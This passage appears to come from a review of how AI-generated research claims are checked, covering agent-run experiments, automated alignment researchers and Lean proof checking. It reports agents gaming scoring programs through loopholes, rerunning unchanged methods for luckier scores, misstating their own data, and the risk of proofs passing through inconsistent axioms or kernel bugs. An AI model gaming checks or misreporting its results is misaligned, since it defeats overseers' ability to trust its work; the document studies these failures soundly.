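| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
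| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Ranked 61.3% of patient pairs correctly | 1.7% on ranking, 37.4% on size of effect | Uncertain |

The 12-gene prostate score easily passed a standard significance test (*p* = 0.007), but that test checks only whether the score has any connection with recurrence. The null model added a comparison with random 12-gene sets, and 37.4% of them had an effect at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing, so almost any dozen genes may carry some information about a patient's prospects.

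The data gave Kosmos no good reason to make the p53 claim, but they do not show that it is wrong, so "false" is too strong. There are only 24 ways to rank four cell lines, and a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance in 2 cases out of 24, or about 8%, so even a true claim could hardly have passed the test.

The CDO1 result is also less secure than it looks. Nusrat and Nusrat tested its robustness against a null model, but they used the datasets Kosmos had already analysed, so they did not replicate it. Of their 10,000 random genes, 39 did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data for strong correlations, it would probably have found a gene like that whether or not the link was real. Testing new cell lines could settle the question, and Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that new data would have been the better test.

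### Hypotheses in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the data do not exist when the AI system makes its proposal. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil, King and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of existing drugs that might kill a standard line of breast cancer cells and spare non-cancerous ones. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the experiment shows clearly how such tests work. The team searched the cancer literature for the 12 pairs GPT-4 proposed and found none of them.

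The researchers then gave each pair a synergy score, which is positive if the two drugs together do more than the better one alone. Of the 12 pairs GPT-4 proposed, five scored above zero and three scored above the positive controls, which were pairs of standard cancer drugs. The controls were a low bar, because GPT-4 had chosen them itself and one scored −2.59. Given a summary of these results, GPT-4 proposed four more pairs, three of which scored above zero.

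In the second round, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues also retested three of the five successful pairs. All three stayed positive, although one score fell from 2.49 to 1.10. They did not retest the highest-scoring pair, itraconazole and atenolol (4.83), even though the top result in a batch is the one most likely to have been inflated by luck.

Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, has had similar tests with leukaemia cells. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that some of its candidate drugs passed, in work that *Nature* published in May 2026. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided the work and decided which experiments to prioritise. The results are evidence for the hypotheses tested, but we can't use them to estimate what share of Co-Scientist's unfiltered ideas would pass such tests. The tests also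 used cells in a dish, so they don't show that the drugs help patients.

These experiments also do little to test the explanation for a result. Part of GPT-4's rationale for pairing cimetidine with disulfiram was that cimetidine reduces stomach acid, which can hardly matter to cells in a dish. That pair failed, but another pair could succeed for reasons unrelated to GPT-4's rationale.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

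Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found AI agents doing just this in a physics simulation. The simulated detector sits in ice and records flashes of light from electrons and muons, which are similar to electrons but heavier. Each agent had to find out whether the arrival times of the light could distinguish the two particles. Eulig ran 20 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

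In four of the 20 trials and three of the eight, an agent reached a result that its data supported but explained it in a way that the same data contradicted. Rerunning the agent's method would have confirmed all seven results, because Eulig counted a result as correct only if a rerun confirmed it.

Three of the agents made the same mistake. Each measured the share of light that arrived early, defining "early" as the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. With the particle 10 metres from the detector, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a compact burst of light with a sharp leading edge.

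The electron events contained about eight times as much light as the muon events, so a few stray late arrivals stretched their duration and the main burst fell into the first quarter. When Eulig measured the light that arrived within a fixed nanosecond of the first flash, the order reversed, with 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles produced little light, the agents' measure gave 51% for each.

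Anyone who had tested the measure only at 10 metres would have accepted both the result and the explanation. Held-out data from 10 metres would not have helped, because the measure really does work there. Eulig therefore proposes a check at a different setting:

1. Write down the agent's explanation for its result.
2. Derive a prediction from it about a nearby condition that the agent did not use as evidence, such as a greater distance. The prediction has to say which of two quantities will be larger.
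3. Find data for that condition, or run the simulation once more.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person for review.

This check caught four of the seven bad explanations. Catching the other three required a comparison with the fixed-nanosecond measure, which was available only because Eulig already knew the answer. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the trials, so catching all seven cannot be treated as a detection rate for new trials. Passing the check does not prove an explanation right, because a wrong explanation can make correct predictions in every case tested.

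An agent's claims still need to be checked even if it has been honest elsewhere. In five trials, Eulig gave agents partly false background information, and all five agents rejected the false part when their data contradicted it. But one of them then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon light had a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table showed 6.73.

### Weak teachers and strong students

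In alignment research, testing a finding on new data often means trying a training method on another dataset or model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports such tests of methods that AI agents had discovered. In the problem the agents were given, a small, weak model labels some training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn as much as possible from those labels. This stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

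The team measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). If *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and *s* its accuracy with the new method, then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%.

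Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset where the model has to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine automated alignment researchers, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. The comparison reflects more than skill, because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

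The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the program that scored them. They never saw the correct answers directly, but each score gave them some information about the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set work more like a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore not strictly a held-out test result.

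For a stricter test, the team applied two of the agents' methods to datasets of maths and coding problems. They allowed themselves to adjust a method's settings but not to add or remove parts. The method with the highest score on the chat data worked on both new datasets. The other worked on maths but failed on code. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before any training, and those guesses were much worse for code. This is a sensible explanation, but the team reached it after seeing the failure, so it needs to be tested on another task where the guesses are poor.

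Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's initial preferences badly, and that a better technique might have worked. There is no evidence yet that the gain carries over to a large commercial model.

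Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. When the team closed one loophole, the agents found others. Methods that exploited accidental patterns in the maths and coding data even did well on harder test questions or ones from a different source, which researchers often use to catch such tricks. Wen and colleagues conclude that future work should test the agents' ideas on datasets kept entirely out of the search.

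### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), the study described earlier with teams of five AARs, follows much of this advice. (This Chen is not the one who led *FABSCORE*.) The AARs worked on ten faults in small open models, and for each fault they tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks. A method's overall score was the geometric mean, across these benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method cannot win by doing well on a single test.

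Before training a model, an AAR had to write a short paper describing its method, with no results. The system froze the paper and attached it unchanged to the eventual score, so the AAR could not invent a new rationale afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data and outside help. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run.

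Freezing the papers works like preregistration, but it fixes only the description of each method. An AAR can still try dozens of methods and promote the best, which was the purpose of the exercise. But the system kept every attempt, so readers know how many there were, which they usually don't know about research published by people.

The AARs' briefing did not mention the hidden benchmark, and the operating system blocked them from accessing the benchmark's data. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard outperformed the untrained model on this benchmark. The table gives the counts and scores that Chen and colleagues report.

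| Fault | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best | What was new in the hidden benchmark | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | Dataset | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | Dataset | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | Dataset and format | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | Dataset | 1.8× |
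| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Format and occupations | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Regulation, from the same benchmark | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Games, from the same benchmark | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Dataset | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Dataset | 2× |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% | Dataset | 2× |

Some hidden benchmarks are more demanding than others. For power seeking, the AARs trained models to do better in some text-based games, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. The hidden test for prompt injection was harder because the model had to use tools instead of just answering questions. Diversity in the visible benchmarks also mattered, as the gains did not generalise when Chen and colleagues let the AARs optimise a single benchmark.

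The team then applied one leading method for each fault to a larger model, and the improvement on the hidden benchmark persisted. In four of the ten cases, the larger model also came from a different developer. This makes the result more convincing because the method could not have depended on a quirk of one model family.

The last test was Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behaviour from the model under test over one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The new methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length. The auditor, the judge and the AARs were all Claude models, so they may miss the same problems.

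The check for side effects was much weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a model's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but no drop was large enough for a method to be rejected. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. Some of the runs started from the same model, so they were not fully independent, but the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions.

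### Against 28 researchers

As a human baseline, the team recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the AARs' methods. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the AARs first overtook the human ideas after 6.4 hours on average.

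The AARs received a score after every attempt, but the human researchers never saw one, so they could not revise their ideas. A sound idea often fails the first time because of a badly chosen setting. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check for side effects, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those ideas. People at leading AI companies might also have had better ideas, or more time to develop them. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that AARs can supply promising methods for people to refine, in numbers that people cannot match. They do not treat it as a direct comparison between AARs and people.

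Chen and colleagues point out that the AARs also had far more chances to get lucky. For a typical fault, the AARs had about 150 scored methods and the researchers had about four.

### The best of 150

Every benchmark score contains some noise, because the test has a limited number of questions and training involves chance. If 150 methods are equally good, their scores will still differ, and the method with the most favourable noise will come top. If the noise is normally distributed and independent across methods, the top score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

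The benchmarks in the August study had around 200 questions each. If a model's true score is 50%, the choice of questions gives its measured score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The table shows how much luck alone would raise the winner's score on one such benchmark.

| Equally good methods tried | Winner's expected excess, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
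|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 11 |

If AARs and people had equally good ideas, the best of 150 ideas would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations.

Averaging four benchmarks halves the noise, but the August study reports results as the share of a gap that a method closed. If the gap is 50 points wide, 5 points gained by luck on the average score is 10% of the gap. By this rough estimate, luck could account for more than a third of the 26% for sycophancy, but only a small part of the 82% for deception. These are upper estimates, because the methods were all tested on the same questions, and an easy set of questions raises every score without favouring any one method.

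Some methods are better than others, so picking the top scorer is still a sensible way to find a good one, although its score tends to be too high. Suppose the true differences between methods are as large as the noise. The best of 150 methods will then score about 3.7 standard deviations of noise above the average method. On average, half of that lead is real and the rest is due to luck.

The remedy is to test the winner once on new questions and report that score. The new noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But if the researcher retests several leading methods and reports the best result, selection begins again on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues explain that this happened in the August study. They used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to take further, so it served as a validation set for that choice. Petri was the fresh test because they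 selected nothing based on its results.

Some AARs exploited the same effect on purpose. A monitor that read the records of 1,601 attempts flagged 39 for cheating, and in 26 of those the AAR had rerun an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a method the study reported. The monitor may have missed others, and the study does not estimate how many.

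A test also stops being fresh once somebody optimises against it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But here Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, and the 65% is the best of many attempts, so a different audit might give a lower figure.

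### Another benchmark is still a proxy

A method that passes a hidden benchmark has generalised from one set of test questions to another. For deception, the AARs improved scores on the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure will state something it knows to be false. The hidden benchmark, DeceptionBench, gives models different reasons to deceive. Doing well on both is good evidence that the model has learned more than the quirks of MASK, but much weaker evidence that it would be honest during several days of unsupervised work, when a lie might help it finish a task in a situation neither benchmark tests.

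Better statistics cannot establish whether a model's behaviour on a benchmark is a good guide to the behaviour the researchers care about. With a million questions in each benchmark, the noise would almost vanish, but they would only know more precisely how the model behaves on questions of that kind. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies, and note that they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous faults may have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one.

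Agreement between different proxies helps somewhat in making the decision. Petri scores improved as the benchmark scores rose, although Petri generates its own scenarios and shares no questions with the benchmarks. But the researchers chose the benchmarks and wrote Petri's instructions with the same ten faults in mind, so both could omit a fault the researchers hadn't thought of.

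## Formal proof checking

A formal proof covers every case its statement describes, including those that even a large benchmark would leave untested. A program can check the proof without running an experiment. Proof checking is the strongest check available for claims that people can write in a formal language.

Formal proof checking also works on arguments too long for anyone to read. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) put the proof's length at about 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line a second would take about 500 days without sleep.

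### How Lean checks a proof

Axiom used Lean, a proof checker that began as a Microsoft project to prove programs correct. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). A user first writes the claim as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. Most of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with roughly 182,000 theorems. The user or an AI agent then supplies a proof object, which sets out the whole argument in a form a program can check.

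A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*. A proof object for the claim "if *n* is even, then *n* + 2 is even" is a small function that takes any *n* and *k* with *n* = 2*k* and returns a number *j* together with evidence that *n* + 2 = 2*j*. Returning *k* + 1 as *j* works, because 2*k* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1). In Lean, every statement is a data type and a proof is a piece of data of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a function returns the right type of data.

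Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and a fixed set of rules. The AI agents and search tools that look for proofs sit outside the kernel, so their mistakes should lead to rejected proofs rather than false theorems. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, as de Moura (2026) notes in *The State of Lean*. Anyone can therefore check a proof without knowing whether a person or an AI found it.

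Lean lets users leave gaps, either by writing the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof or by declaring any statement an axiom, which the kernel then takes as given. A careful checker therefore looks for both. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, reports that the "released proofs" of an AI system called Goedel-Prover-V2 contained only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

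Extra axioms can be legitimate, for example when a proof relies on an earlier theorem that nobody has formalised. But the Lean user Jason Rute reckons that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust (forum discussion, Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

### A checked theorem with no content

The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that anything satisfies them. Lean accepts this theorem:

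```lean
theorem no_failures (failures : ℕ)
    (few : failures < 5) (many : failures > 10) :
    failures = 0 := by
  omega
```

A theorem can state that if a number of failures is both below 5 and above 10, then it is zero. The theorem is true, but no number meets both conditions, so it never applies. `omega`, a Lean tool for whole-number arithmetic, proves it at once because anything follows from a contradiction. It would prove `failures = 1000` from the same conditions just as easily.

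The contradiction is obvious here because both assumptions are on the same line. In a real project, they might be in different files or hidden inside definitions. Rute warns that an AI system could make a worthless proof look believable by declaring inconsistent assumptions before the theorem.

A prover can check whether a theorem's assumptions are contradictory by trying to derive a contradiction from them alone. If it finds one, the theorem applies to nothing, but failing to find one is inconclusive because the prover may not have searched far enough. A better test is to construct an example that meets every assumption, which proves that the theorem applies to something.

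### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it asserts |
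|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever, with bounded energy |
| B | Repeating | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | For some start and force, no flow stays smooth forever with bounded energy |
| D | Repeating | Smooth | For some start and force, no flow stays smooth forever |

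OpenAI set AI agents to work on all four in September 2026, giving A and B to some groups and C and D to others. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They found a proof of C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages. In their solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

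Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours formalising the proof and checking it in Lean. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* compares this with a 2005 rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. If a research page takes 20 times as long, formalising the 166-page paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, states the theorem that the kernel verified: for every positive viscosity, there exist smooth initial data and forcing "for which no global smooth solution with ...". Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the Lean theorem without reading the agents' messages or the 166 pages. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

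People still had to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it to check that words such as "smooth" and "solution" meant the same as in the official problem. This is easy to get wrong. In a January 2026 discussion from the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), the Lean user Tomas Skrivan said that an earlier formal version of the problem, which he remembered as mostly AI-generated, was wrong. In that version, a solution came with a time *T* that was a real number, and therefore finite. The official problem asks about flows that last forever, and mathematicians have long known that smooth flows exist for some finite time.

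Readers also had to notice which statement OpenAI had proved. Statements C and D allow an outside force, so the September result did not show that a fluid can break down on its own. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), written soon afterwards, still treats the unforced question as open. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster answered it in November with a heavily AI-assisted proof that has its own Lean version.

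A certificate doesn't show where the ideas came from. OpenAI writes that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's related work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### The proof in prose

OpenAI also published an ordinary proof in English and equations, which the kernel never checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this matters with a small example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this that factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean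 accepted it even though the original argument was wrong.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, the prose and the Lean code differ in at least two places. In one lemma, the paper uses the first *m* + 4 derivatives of one function to bound the first *m* derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different formula and a different proof in Lean.

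Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof is valid regardless of what the paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the prose proof is wrong. But a mathematician who cites the lemma would rely on the *m* + 4 version, which the Lean theorem does not establish.

People have also worked through the argument themselves. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), from Fudan University, uses two of OpenAI's ideas to prove the same kind of breakdown, but the simplified proof is still more than 110 pages long.

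Some new proofs exist only in Lean, with no prose version. Tao describes one that Alpöge generated with an internal AI model, an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers). He expects mathematicians to need some time to work out its strategy. Computational Complexity observes that researchers now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they can explain it properly.

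### How often formal statements are wrong

Misformalisation occurs when a formal statement has a different meaning from the informal claim it is supposed to express. A statement that is too strong is often false, so people may notice the mistake when nobody can prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because an AI system can prove it and the kernel will accept the proof.

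Mistakes in formalising statements are common even among specialists. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of mostly open problems in Lean, had 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, or about one fix for every seven statements. The share of statements with errors could be higher or lower, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain errors that nobody has found.

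Browning and colleagues also spent ten months formalising the main results of 50 papers from the *Annals*, a leading journal. Mathematicians with experience of Lean reviewed every statement in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50, or 22% (95% confidence interval roughly 13% to 35%). The team fixed these before publication, and nobody has found another since.

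In another seven papers, the audit found assumptions missing from the published theorem itself. One theorem bounded a positive quantity by a multiple of log *ℓ* without requiring *ℓ* to be at least 2. If *ℓ* is 1, the bound is zero and the theorem is false. The authors surely meant to exclude this trivial case, but a formal statement has to do so explicitly.

The 22% might be higher for harder material. The team had rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their main results would be to state in Lean, and 47 of the 50 papers it formalised came from the two easiest levels.

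Formal statements written with less care match the original problems less often. Yang and colleagues audited 635 proofs by two AI provers, and the kernel accepted every one. But an automated comparison of meaning suggested that 15.2% of one prover's test statements did not match the original problems. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit, which judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful.

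A certificate may also cover much less than the paper it accompanies. *The Positive Defect Problem* comes with a Lean library about a possible route to the unforced Navier–Stokes problem, but the library's theorems concern only sequences and functions of real numbers. The library assumes, without proof, what it needs from the fluid equations. The paper states this, but someone who heard only that Lean had checked it could easily assume that the check covered the fluid equations too.

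### Ways to catch a wrong statement

Comparator, a tool from the Lean team, prevents a prover from substituting a different statement for the one it was asked to prove. Somebody writes a short file containing the trusted statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the prover submits a solution separately. Comparator confirms that the solution proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms, then passes the exported proof to the kernel in a separate process. Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026) recommend it for proofs that might be dishonest. If the trusted statement doesn't express the intended claim, Comparator will still accept a proof of it.

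To catch that error, someone has to compare the statement with the original claim. Many mathematicians cannot read Lean, so Prove2Me, a platform for joint formalisation projects, has an AI agent translate each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. The agent sees the Lean code and its definitions but not the source, so it cannot copy the intended meaning from it. A person then compares the translation with the source.

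In one example, the Lean statement about two sets of numbers was named "complement formulation." The translation showed that nothing in the statement required the sets to be complements, or even related. The person then had to decide whether that matched the source.

Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back into prose can be unfaithful too. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, so people can still get a particular statement right, but it means no program will ever remove the need for judgement.

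*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system for formalising research papers. A program first deletes the comments from the code, because a comment that describes what the code should do can mislead the judge. Two different models then each translate the code back without seeing the source, and Theo also compares the code with the source directly. If another agent confirms a single error, the system rejects the statement. Using two models helps when one misreads the code, but both may miss an assumption that mathematicians usually leave unstated.

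Theo also tests new definitions by trying to prove familiar facts about them. For instance, if a project defines the distance between two points of a network, it should be possible to prove that the distance is the same in both directions. A failed proof may mean that the definition is wrong, or only that the prover is weak. A wrong definition can also pass if it satisfies all the facts the agents chose.

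Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test whole statements in a similar way. From the informal claim, their program generates related statements, or probes, some of which should follow from the claim and some of which should not. It then checks whether Lean can derive them from the formal statement. To catch statements that are too strong as well as too weak, it also tests whether probes imply the formal statement. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the detection rates imply the following false pass rates:

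| Check | Wrong statements accepted |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well formed | 58.8% |
| An AI model judges the match | 36.7% |
| Probe tests | 10.4% |

The probes also rejected 3.0% of the correct statements. If 220 of 1,000 statements were wrong, as in the *Annals* project before the AI audit, the probes would accept about 23 wrong statements and 757 correct ones. The probes may do worse on real projects, because they target four common types of error, such as a missing assumption, and the benchmark tests those same types. The method also misses differences of convention that do not affect what Lean can prove.

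People can check a few statements more thoroughly than they can check thousands. In a Prove2Me project, people audit only the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and some milestone results. The person in charge has to confirm each one individually. AI agents can then add any number of intermediate steps without human review, because the kernel checks that the steps lead to the audited theorem.

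This is probably the best approach for important results, but the *Annals* project shows that expert readers can miss errors in even a small core. The core can also be large, since some of the *Annals* theorems depend on so many definitions missing from Mathlib that writing them would be a major research project.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Everything so far assumes that the kernel works. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI help and containing no `sorry`. Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts.

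The disproof exploited a kernel bug involving nested inductive types, which are data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026), if such a type had a parameter that its definition never used, part of the type could bypass the type checker. This made it possible to prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and from that any theorem.

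According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour and merged it after Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements.

The Collatz bug was the second kernel bug in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the other with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator. The Collatz bug did get past Comparator. Nanoda did not share that bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated flaw in Nanoda. A second checker gives much less protection if someone designs a proof to fool both. Lean's notes on a later release still suggest running Nanoda alongside Comparator, because Nanoda catches some bugs that Comparator alone would miss.

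An honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug, because the exploit needs a strange definition that few mathematicians would write. AI agents are a greater worry, because an agent whose only goal is to get a proof accepted may try anything that achieves it. The automated alignment researchers behaved similarly when they reran unchanged methods in the hope of a better score.

People can recheck old certificates after each kernel repair. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code uses Lean 4.34.0-rc2, a later version than the one with the Collatz repair. Misformalisation is still much more likely than a kernel bug to cause a false pass, since a single collection has had hundreds of fixes to its statements.

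### What alignment researchers can prove

Some claims in alignment research are already close to theorems. Researchers can prove results about oversight protocols, such as what a debate can establish under given assumptions. For a simpler example, suppose a company reviews each action of an AI agent with a probability of 5%, independently of everything else. The chance that it reviews none of 50 harmful actions is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Lean can check this calculation, but not whether the reviewers would recognise a harmful action or whether the agent can predict which actions they will review.

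Formal proofs can also establish bounds on neural networks. For example, suppose a tiny network takes two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and outputs max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*). Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the output cannot exceed 2. This simple proof covers infinitely many inputs, but the bound is loose because the two parts can never both be positive. The true maximum is 1, and to find it, a prover has to consider the cases *x* > *y* and *x* ≤ *y* separately.

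If each of a network's *n* units can behave in two ways, there can be up to 2*ⁿ* cases, far too many to check one by one in a large language model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small networks trained to pick the largest number from a short list. They got tighter bounds from short proofs when they better understood how the networks worked. However, most of what people ask a chatbot lacks the obvious right answer that this task has.

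Properties of ordinary code are more promising targets for proof, because programs follow exact rules. Fountoulakis and colleagues audited the five leading entries in a contest for fast matrix software, in which some participants had used AI coding agents. All five had passed every contest test, but on 1,050 new cases from the contest's own generator, the winner failed 155 and the other four failed between 3 and 357, while the standard routine failed none. A proved error bound would cover every input that meets its assumptions, although someone would still have to show that the program follows the algorithm in the proof. In alignment research, the same approach could show that a program keeps an AI agent from reading certain files.

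The claim "This model is not scheming" has no agreed formal statement. A scheming model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. To state the claim in Lean, someone would have to define what it means for a model to have an aim and hide it, in terms of the billions of numbers inside a network. When the meaning of an *Annals* theorem was unclear, Browning and colleagues could ask the mathematicians who had written it, but nobody can settle the meaning of "scheming" that way. A researcher could choose a definition and prove that a model satisfies it, but others could still doubt that the definition captures what worries them.

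### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way around part of this problem. Instead of proving that a model has good intentions, they want to prove limits on what it can do to the world. Their approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
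- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant. The world model could be a set of equations for how the valves affect pressure, with margins for error. The specification might require that the chance of dangerous pressure in any year stays below one in a million. The verifier would try to prove that the controller meets this limit. The controller's aims would not matter, as long as it affects the plant only through the valves.

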